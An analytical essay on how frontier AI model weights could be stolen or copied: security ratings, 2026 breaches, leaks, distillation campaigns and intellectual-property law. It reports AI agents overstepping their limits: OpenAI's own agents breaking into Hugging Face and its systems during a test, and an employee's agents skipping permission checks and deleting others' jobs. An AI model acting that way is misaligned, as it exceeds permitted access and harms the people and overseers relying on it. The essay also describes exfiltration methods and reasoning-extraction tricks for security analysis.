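Good open-weight models should weaken the motive to steal weights, since a stolen model is worth only its advantage over the free ones. But Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report, as summarised in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that theft becomes relatively more attractive as the company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. Both effects could be real. The first applies mostly to attackers who want a good general model, and the second to those who want a particular model without its safeguards.

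There is little direct evidence about attackers' intentions. OpenAI has warned its staff about competitors and state-sponsored actors, and trains them with scenarios such as a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, but this training only shows what the company fears. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major developers had said to him that they were "probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was 90% sure that both had Chinese spies on their staff, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called that claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are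 spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

At least one intelligence agency has very probably tried to place or recruit somebody at these companies. But a former researcher's figure of 90%, given without supporting evidence, should not change anyone's estimate much. Even a spy on the staff might not be able to copy the weights, depending on the company's internal defences.

### How the defences work

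RAND identified 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised software, use someone else's login, defeat the system that grants access, or bypass it entirely. The other categories are attacks particular to AI, access to the company's data or networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. A defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. Disk encryption, for example, does not prevent theft by an employee who is authorised to decrypt the disk.

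The priorities in RAND's study included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins. RAND also recommended confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. None of the priority measures was widely in place in 2024, though RAND judged all of them feasible within a year.

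One of the simplest defences is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |

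A thief could copy the weights overnight on the fast connection but would need almost four weeks on the slowest, which gives the security team time to notice an unexplained transfer. Limiting connection speed works as a defence because weights are enormous compared with the text a model produces. At about four characters per token, a cluster that produces a million tokens a second sends out only 32 megabits a second.

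The developer cannot set the limit below the traffic its customers need, and at 32 megabits a second, sending out the file would take eight days. A thief who stored the weights at four bits per parameter would halve every transfer time in the table, and one who carried out a disk would avoid the limit. The limit also does not protect training methods, because they may fit in a short email.

A thief might steal weights by disguising them as ordinary answers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its goals, describes a prototype that checks whether the text leaving its servers came from a particular model. A working version should make such a disguise much harder.

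The risk of theft also depends on how many people can copy the weights. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one attempt is 39%. With 20 people, it is 2%. If every copy needs approval from two of the 20, a theft requires two dishonest colleagues, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. Assuming independence understates this last risk, because a foreign service that recruits one employee may well look for a second. Still, cutting access from 500 people to 20 helps a great deal under almost any assumption.

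### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3), citing two people familiar with security assessments. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

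On RAND's scale, this means the two companies can probably stop ordinary criminals, may or may not stop a well-funded syndicate or a determined insider, and probably cannot stop a serious operation by a state. Nobody has published the assessments, so outsiders cannot tell which measures were missing. RAND intended the levels as guidelines, not as a pass-or-fail test. A developer could have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3 because of one gap.

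Anthropic's account is consistent with the leaked rating. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company claims protection only against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It expressly excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that can chain together unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer meets that higher standard. The report lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, physical login keys and a fresh login every hour for powerful accounts. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten from the public version, without indicating which six.

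This is fairly strong evidence for the third premise, because a company about to sell shares to the public has little reason to understate its security. OpenAI has been less specific. It told the Financial Times that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

The two companies do not seem to have moved up the scale quickly. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers between SL2 and SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 might take five years of research and heavy investment. But a company can do a lot of security work and still have the same rating, because attackers have improved as well. Anthropic says defence gets harder even without new attackers, because it keeps adding computing power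 from suppliers whose security varies and because AI models get better at attacking faster than defenders can adapt.

The spread of suppliers is awkward for a company that sells access. Because Claude also runs in other companies' clouds, its weights, or parts of them, sit on hardware that Anthropic does not own or maintain. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further down the chain. This report from 2025 by Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, warns that key components of US data centres come from China and that an adversary could tamper with many of them. (*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that powers other than China have probably penetrated American AI developers too.)

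### What more security costs

OpenAI began tightening its internal rules in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1. It divided sensitive work into "tents", so employees could discuss a project only with colleagues admitted to it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans and kept some systems offline. It blocked unapproved internet connections to protect weights, according to Babel's *FT*.

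Anthropic started a larger effort in April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two main reasons. The company had built a model good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its use of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had outgrown its controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

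The direct cost of this was small. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, the total is about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company mainly gave up progress on its products.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks later than planned, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Mathur reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the lead over China. Competitors in the United States are often only a few months apart, so the delay could erase a large part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI, or noticeably widen OpenAI's lead.

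Much stronger protection would change how the companies work. Rosen's list includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolation soon. It had put off the corresponding physical controls in favour of other work. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

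A developer can isolate the machines on which it trains an unreleased model, although this makes the work less convenient. Once millions of customers use a model over the internet, the developer can no longer isolate it in the same way, so the strictest protection would suit models that are not for sale.

Security takes up a developer's staff and delays its work, but other people would bear much of the harm if a hostile state stole the weights. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. Five people familiar with OpenAI told the newspaper that staff had warned management about weak security since before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and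 states. One of the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026.

Prestige may matter as well as money. Lebanon24, summarising a Vox investigation, reports that research on making AI systems follow human goals has had more prestige inside these companies than everyday cybersecurity.

### Two leaks of weights

The clearest cases of weights getting out are leaks. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and shared the weights with researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody, probably one of the many people Meta had approved, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people were passing the files directly to each other.

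Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller LLaMA models on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg criticising Meta's handling of the release. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak may have influenced that decision by showing how much outsiders would build on the model, though Meta had other reasons to publish.

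The leak increased law-abiding customers' bargaining power only indirectly. Some of the free software that people wrote to run LLaMA later made it easy to run models that customers were allowed to use.

In the second case, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2024. Users noticed that it behaved a lot like Mistral's private models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an overenthusiastic employee at one of the company's early customers had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Mensch left the files up and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

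Neither company suffered obvious damage. But neither model was the best of its time, and Meta had already given LLaMA to a large group of people. The two leaks are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if somebody posted the weights of Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest model.

The Miqu leak shows why developers dislike letting customers hold copies. Mistral could secure its own servers but had to trust its customer's staff. A bank that wants to run a closed model on its own machines asks the developer to take the same risk, and the developer may refuse or charge heavily. As developers become more afraid of leaks, customers who want control over their models have to turn more to open weights.

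### Espionage and trade secrets

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum for employees. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, says that executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later.

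In the best-documented espionage case, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for companies in China. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* reports that he was accused of taking more than 500 confidential files, which described the building blocks of the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. A jury found him guilty in early 2026.

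Ding's files would have helped a company build AI infrastructure, but they did not contain a finished model. The case still supports the second premise, because it shows that an insider at a leading developer would take AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. It also bears on the third premise, because Ding copied hundreds of files before anybody stopped him, even though Google is one of the richest and most experienced technology companies in the world.

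Gladstone AI reports a more alarming but much vaguer case, in which attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a top American technology company. It has not publicly named the company, dated the theft or specified what was taken, which could be weights, code or the plans of the building. Outsiders therefore can neither confirm the theft nor rule it out, and the report should count for little as evidence compared with a criminal trial.

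### The breaches of 2026

Outsiders, insiders and AI agents all got further into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 than the companies intended. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) compares three of the incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another.

| Month | Who was responsible | What they reached | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
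| April | Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks | No, according to Anthropic |
| July | Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI | OpenAI's internal code and employees' ChatGPT accounts | No |
| July | OpenAI's own AI agents, during a test | 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's systems | No report of it |
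| October | An OpenAI engineer, according to prosecutors | Possibly conversations in an executive meeting room | OpenAI has no indication of it |
| October | Cathedral, a security start-up | Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, including staff messages | No, according to Anthropic |

In the April incident, the contractors obtained and misused a key that let them send questions to the model as a customer would. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. Answers from a restricted model can be valuable, but the contractors never had the model itself.

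Hacktron and Cathedral were both looking for flaws to report. Hacktron needed less than 72 hours and under $3,000 worth of AI use, and OpenAI paid it a $6,500 reward. Cathedral's human researchers failed after a few days of trying, but its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the significance of its findings and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells AI security to the US government, so it profits from alarming results. But Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

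These break-ins are compatible with a rating near SL3, because RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its weights. A developer can guard its weights closely while running its payroll on the same software as other companies. Infobae takes roughly this view, saying that the intruders all came in through the ordinary office side of the business and that none got near a model.

That is only partly reassuring, because researchers who report flaws have reasons to stop early, and Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. A hostile intruder could have got at least as far as they did. Staff messages can also reveal who has access to what. Joshua Saxe, a former OpenAI researcher, told Vox that such messages could expose how a company trains its models even if the intruder never gets the weights, according to Lebanon24.

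Hacktron's budget puts its operation in one of RAND's two weakest classes of attacker, yet the operation reached OpenAI's internal code. RAND set those budgets in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a skilled hacker's work. If agents keep getting cheaper and better, a few people may be able to carry out an operation that once took ten professionals several months, and a developer would have to improve its defences just to keep its rating.

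The July incident with OpenAI's own agents does not fit any of RAND's classes, because no outsider had sent them. During a cybersecurity test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems during the same period. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out plans to protect its research network, confine what running programs can do and test its defences automatically. Anthropic now also counts its own models among the things that might break out of its systems.

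The case with the most open questions involves a recording device that somebody plugged in behind a television in an executive meeting room at OpenAI, where it stayed for days. Investigators found a second device in a bag in another room. Prosecutors charged an engineer who worked at OpenAI. Mint reports that his lawyer stressed that the charge was only for breaking a federal law on recordings, and that nobody had accused his client of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The court has not decided the case, and the charge, even if true, would amount to eavesdropping rather than weight theft.

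### What the lack of a confirmed theft can show

No frontier developer had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by early December 2026. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out that the Financial Times report contained no evidence of one either. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to become public.

Suppose that before looking at the record, somebody puts the chance that a theft has happened at *p*, and that a theft would have come to light by now with probability *d*. After hearing of none, the chance should be

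*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 30%, the chance falls to 4% if nine in ten thefts would come to light, to 18% if half would, and to 28% if only one in ten would.

The value of *d* depends heavily on the culprit. Someone who leaks weights usually wants other people to have them, so a leak becomes known almost at once. The public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has publicly leaked Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. A criminal who demanded a ransom or looked for buyers would probably also attract attention, but an intelligence agency would try to keep its copy secret for as long as possible.

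A company might not notice that its model weights have been stolen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose use of AI the company was not recording. The employee's agent started helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, which a thief who only copied files would not cause. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but as of August its monitoring still did not cover every employee or every use of the sensitive clusters.

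And a victim that does notice might not tell anyone, as OpenAI's handling of the 2023 hack shows.

Indirect evidence mildly suggests that Chinese companies have not obtained stolen American weights. If one of them had been running such weights, its models should have caught up suddenly, but independent measures still put the best open models several months behind. A company that sold a stolen model unchanged might also be caught, because the model would answer questions just as the original does. American officials and developers have accused Chinese companies mainly of distillation, and they would have had good reason to mention stolen weights if they could prove a theft. This evidence does not help show whether a government has stolen weights and kept them for its own hackers.

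Experts who know the companies disagree more about whether weights have been stolen than about whether they could be. *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, by Nelson, quotes Kokotajlo telling Vox that "if China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff". The security ratings support that judgement of China's ability. Amodei made the most direct public statement on whether China has taken any weights when he said in November that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. He can speak only for Anthropic, and only about intrusions it has detected.

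## Copying by distillation and who owns a model

Distillation lets a company train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, without access to its weights. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused most of China's leading developers of doing this on a large scale. American officials call it theft, but the law treats it very differently from the theft of weights. People who train models disagree about how much distillation helps.

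### Where copied answers enter training

Developers first train a large model to predict ordinary text, usually trillions of tokens. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, they show it questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers mostly help with supervised fine-tuning. Developers have used about a million questions for this, and finding good questions is often harder than getting the answers.

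Copying answers for this purpose is cheap. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model. Using Fable throughout reinforcement learning would cost far more. If Fable had to judge 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, reading them would cost $20 million, and sending two trillion tokens to another company's servers would be hard to do unnoticed. Lambert rejects the idea that Chinese developers use the strongest American models this way, because he thinks they couldn't afford it and the judgements would be too messy to help much.

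Lambert expects copied answers to help a developer most when it moves into an area where it is weak, such as a physics test on which American models are far ahead. The answers would give the developer a start, but most of the work would remain. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions of Kimi K3, then trained a single model to learn from all nine.

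Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's final performance. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Research teams that publish their whole training process have struggled to benefit from stronger teachers, and a smaller model has often worked better. A developer that loses access to Claude may therefore find an adequate teacher among open-weight models, and nobody can cut off its access to those.

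### What imitation misses

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that imitation alone can produce a good agent. Suppose a model has learned to carry out long tasks by copying a teacher's recorded work, and at each step it has a small chance ε of doing something the teacher would not have done. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

| Chance of a departure at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
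|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

One departure from the teacher's behavior can lead to others, because it puts the student in a situation that the teacher's records do not cover. For example, a good programming model rarely deletes the wrong file, so its records give a student few examples of how to recover from that mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning has made such mistakes in training and has had a chance to learn how to correct them.

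The formula gives the chance of a departure, which may be harmless or even an improvement, so the chance of failure is lower. A developer can also start with imitation and then add reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes. Alternatively, the student can attempt the task and have the teacher correct it, which produces examples of exactly the situations the student gets into. Doing this with a competitor's closed model requires access throughout training, which gives the competitor more time to notice.

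An imitator also loses a lot when a developer hides its model's reasoning. Suppose a model checks a company's accounts and reports that one invoice was entered twice. The visible answer is a single sentence, but the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, in which the model compares totals, tries several explanations and rejects all but one. Training on the sentence teaches the student what a good report looks like but very little about how to find the error. Taboga considers the reasoning the most valuable part for a copier, and Lambert says the answers would be very hard to train on without it.

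Many developers therefore show customers only a summary or nothing at all. Taboga argues that this raises the cost of distillation but not of ordinary use. That is mostly right, although customers who want to know why the model made a mistake lose useful information too.

Copiers have tried to get the reasoning anyway, for example by giving the model a finished answer and asking it to write out steps that could have led there. These steps may differ from the model's original reasoning, but they can still be useful for training. Anthropic has since built software to detect these requests. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic said early evidence showed a fall of 90% to 99% in the data distillers collected.

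### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) remains one of the most detailed accusations. It alleges that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
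| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Request data, servers, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic blocked an account, another took its place. No single request looked suspicious, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that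 model within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that people at these companies collected Claude's answers in bulk. Anthropic has the records, and a match with named employees is hard to explain any other way. But Anthropic has not published them, and it uses the findings in the same document to argue for controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. Its evidence also cannot show what the companies did with the answers. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

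Anthropic expanded the accusation in September to seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with 151 million exchanges that targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the seven allegedly fed Claude conversations between users and the developers' own models, or bought transcripts from resellers. Others allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude in secret. A customer testing one of those developers' models would then have received Claude's answers and overrated the Chinese model.

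### Accusations from OpenAI and the US government

OpenAI complained about distillation before Anthropic did. On 30 September it reported disrupting a campaign that began in July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot.

Anonymous sources later told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The sources said Anthropic's better defences had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. These claims are plausible, but nobody has published technical evidence for them, and neither OpenAI nor the two Chinese companies had confirmed them when IBTimes UK covered the story.

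American agencies go further than the developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy. It says they have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them, and checked whether developers had deliberately made the answers worse.

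EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Billions of tokens is far less than the 20 trillion a Moonshot executive mentioned when explaining the company's training methods, but it would be plenty for supervised fine-tuning, where a million good examples is a large collection. The volume of copying therefore doesn't show whether the word "core" is accurate.

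Chinese officials have called distillation a standard technique. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they told American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry, often to make small models that are cheap to run.

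American companies distil competitors' models too. According to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and called the practice common in the industry. This makes it hard to treat the technique as peculiarly Chinese, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

### Whether Kimi K3 came from Fable

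On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he described an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Neither published the evidence.

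Moonshot AI's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to new designs. After Kratsios's post, the Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports this reply along with those of outside experts who called the accusations political and reckless. (Most accounts date K3's release to 16 July.)

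Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release in early June; on 1 July Anthropic was bringing the model back. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) mentions that the government had temporarily put export controls on Fable in between, after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Fable therefore first came out about six weeks before K3, though Moonshot may not have been able to use it for all of that time.

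Collecting the answers would not have taken long. At Fable's usual speed of 73 tokens per second, 1,000 simultaneous requests would produce a million 10,000-token answers in about 38 hours. The training afterwards takes much longer. Six weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, and probably too short to redo fine-tuning and all the reinforcement learning after it. It might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers near the end of training. The timing therefore rules out the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

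Experts disagree about that smaller contribution. Lambert thinks Fable, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, believes that Moonshot distilled Claude, and probably Fable in particular, but that this falls far short of explaining K3's performance. He also points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fitted the existing Chinese trend. If Fable had given K3 a large boost, the score would probably be above the trend, unless copying had already helped to produce that trend.

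### What a model's name for itself can prove

Users noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that on 17 July, K3 did so in four of ten conversations when asked who it was. Three days later it did so in none of 40, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could also be led to give technical names for particular Claude versions, such as one from November 2025. Colville writes in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Greenblatt concluded K3 had learned from an older Claude model's data, but not from Fable 5.

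Self-identification as Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up the name from the many Claude conversations people post online. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found 38 that identified themselves as something else. The technical names are more specific, but programmers also publish code that contains them.

The style of K3's answers, however, suggests a source other than Claude. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its honest answers with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you". K3 did so 11% of the time, and telling it that it was Claude made no difference. Its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's, and Greenblatt found its hidden reasoning more like that of OpenAI's models. K3 may have learned from several companies' models, or Moonshot's later training may have obscured the signs of copying.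 Given Anthropic's account records, K3 probably learned something from older Claude models, but there is no good public evidence that it learned much from Fable.

None of this measures how much ability K3 gained from distillation. The number of exchanges doesn't show it either, since MiniMax allegedly made almost four times as many as Moonshot and had a weaker model. A rich company, at least, can build a near-frontier model without distillation. A reader's comment on *Do your capabilities homework* cites Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as an example.

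The direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a competitor's answers and one without, and compare them after reinforcement learning. Only a developer could afford to do this at K3's size, and a developer accused of copying has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic's new defences provide a rougher test. If Claude's answers were very important to Chinese models, those models should fall further behind once their developers lose access to most of the answers. But this test will not work if the developers have switched to OpenAI's models.

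### Who owns the weights

American copyright protects original works by human authors, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. A developer can argue that the weights express creative choices its staff made when they selected the training data and designed the model. The counterargument is that a program calculated every number. The expense of training doesn't help the developer's claim, because in 1991 the Supreme Court refused copyright to a telephone directory's listings despite the work of compiling them. Europe has a separate right for databases, but the EU's highest court held in 2004 that it protects investment in gathering existing data rather than in creating new data. Training seems to create new data, so this right seems not to cover weights.

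This uncertainty matters most for open-weight models. If copyright doesn't protect K3's weights, Moonshot can enforce its licence only against companies that agreed to it. A large host that got the files from somebody else might refuse to share its revenue, and customers would probably pay less. Moonshot could still offer such hosts technical help or early access to the next model, so they might pay anyway.

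Trade-secret law fits closed weights much better. It protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer does not have to show that anyone was creative, and a thief can face prison, as Linwei Ding's conviction over Google's files shows. But publication ends the protection, so Moonshot cannot claim that K3's weights are secret. A closed developer with careless security might also have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps.

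### Who owns the answers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. In the United States there may be no such rights, because courts and the Copyright Office have refused copyright for material that a machine made without a human author. The experts Shen quotes relied on this point in disputing the word "theft". Colville cites the commentator Kevin Xu for the same view, and notes that people openly offer collections of Fable's answers on Hugging Face for distillation.

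A developer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. OpenAI's agreement generally forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Kratsios's accusations concern breaches of both the developers' terms of service and export rules, Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. But a contract binds only those who accept it. A Chinese developer that buys answers from a reseller may not have accepted the terms, and someone who later downloads its open-weight model certainly has not. Even when the breach is clear, damages are hard to recover, because the developer would have to prove how much the copied answers were worth and then collect from a company in China.

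Trade-secret law might help developers in some cases. It allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, so a distiller can say that it only studied answers the developer had sold. But an American appeals court ruled in 2020 that using a program to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes could be wrongful even though anybody could look up each quote. Lying to get access also counts against the copier. The alleged use of stolen credit cards and access keys would be illegal regardless of who owns the answers.

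The same contracts affect honest customers. Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant that runs on GPT-5.6, and it wants to train a small model on the answers it has already paid for. That would give it a cheap alternative and a stronger position in its next negotiation with OpenAI. The contract may forbid such training if the company's product competes with one of OpenAI's. K3's licence has no such restriction. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from the earlier Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Open-weight models can therefore help customers who don't run them for everyday work.

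### What a developer could do about a leaked model

A developer whose closed weights leaked could sue the leaker for breach of contract and misuse of a trade secret, but few employees could pay for the damage. It could also ask a court to stop others from using the weights if they knew, or should have known, where the files came from. Such an order would work against a large company with offices and bank accounts, but it would do little about anonymous users or companies abroad.

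A developer whose model leaks has little time to act, because information stops being secret once it has spread widely. After programmers published a way to unlock DVDs, a California appeals court refused in 2004 to uphold an order against a man who had posted the program, partly because so many other people had already distributed it. Large AI models might spread more slowly, since few people can store and run them, so a developer that acted within hours would have a better chance of protecting the secret.

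The quickest remedy is a takedown notice under copyright law, which websites usually obey without a court order. Meta used such notices against copies of LLaMA in 2023. The notices depend on copyright in the weights, which may not exist, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to go to court to dispute it.

### Claims against the developers themselves

Closed developers have also been sued for copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need permission for it. The New York Times and other publishers have sued OpenAI over its use of their articles.

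Critics call it hypocritical for a company to train on other people's writing and then object when others train on its model's answers. They are partly right, but the legal positions differ. Authors usually hold copyright in their writing and have no contract with the developer. The developer usually has no copyright in its model's answers, so it relies on its contract with the distiller. A broad fair-use ruling would help developers against authors but weaken any copyright claim by developers against distillers. It would not excuse training on pirated books or using fraudulent accounts to collect answers.

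### Does copying discourage investment?

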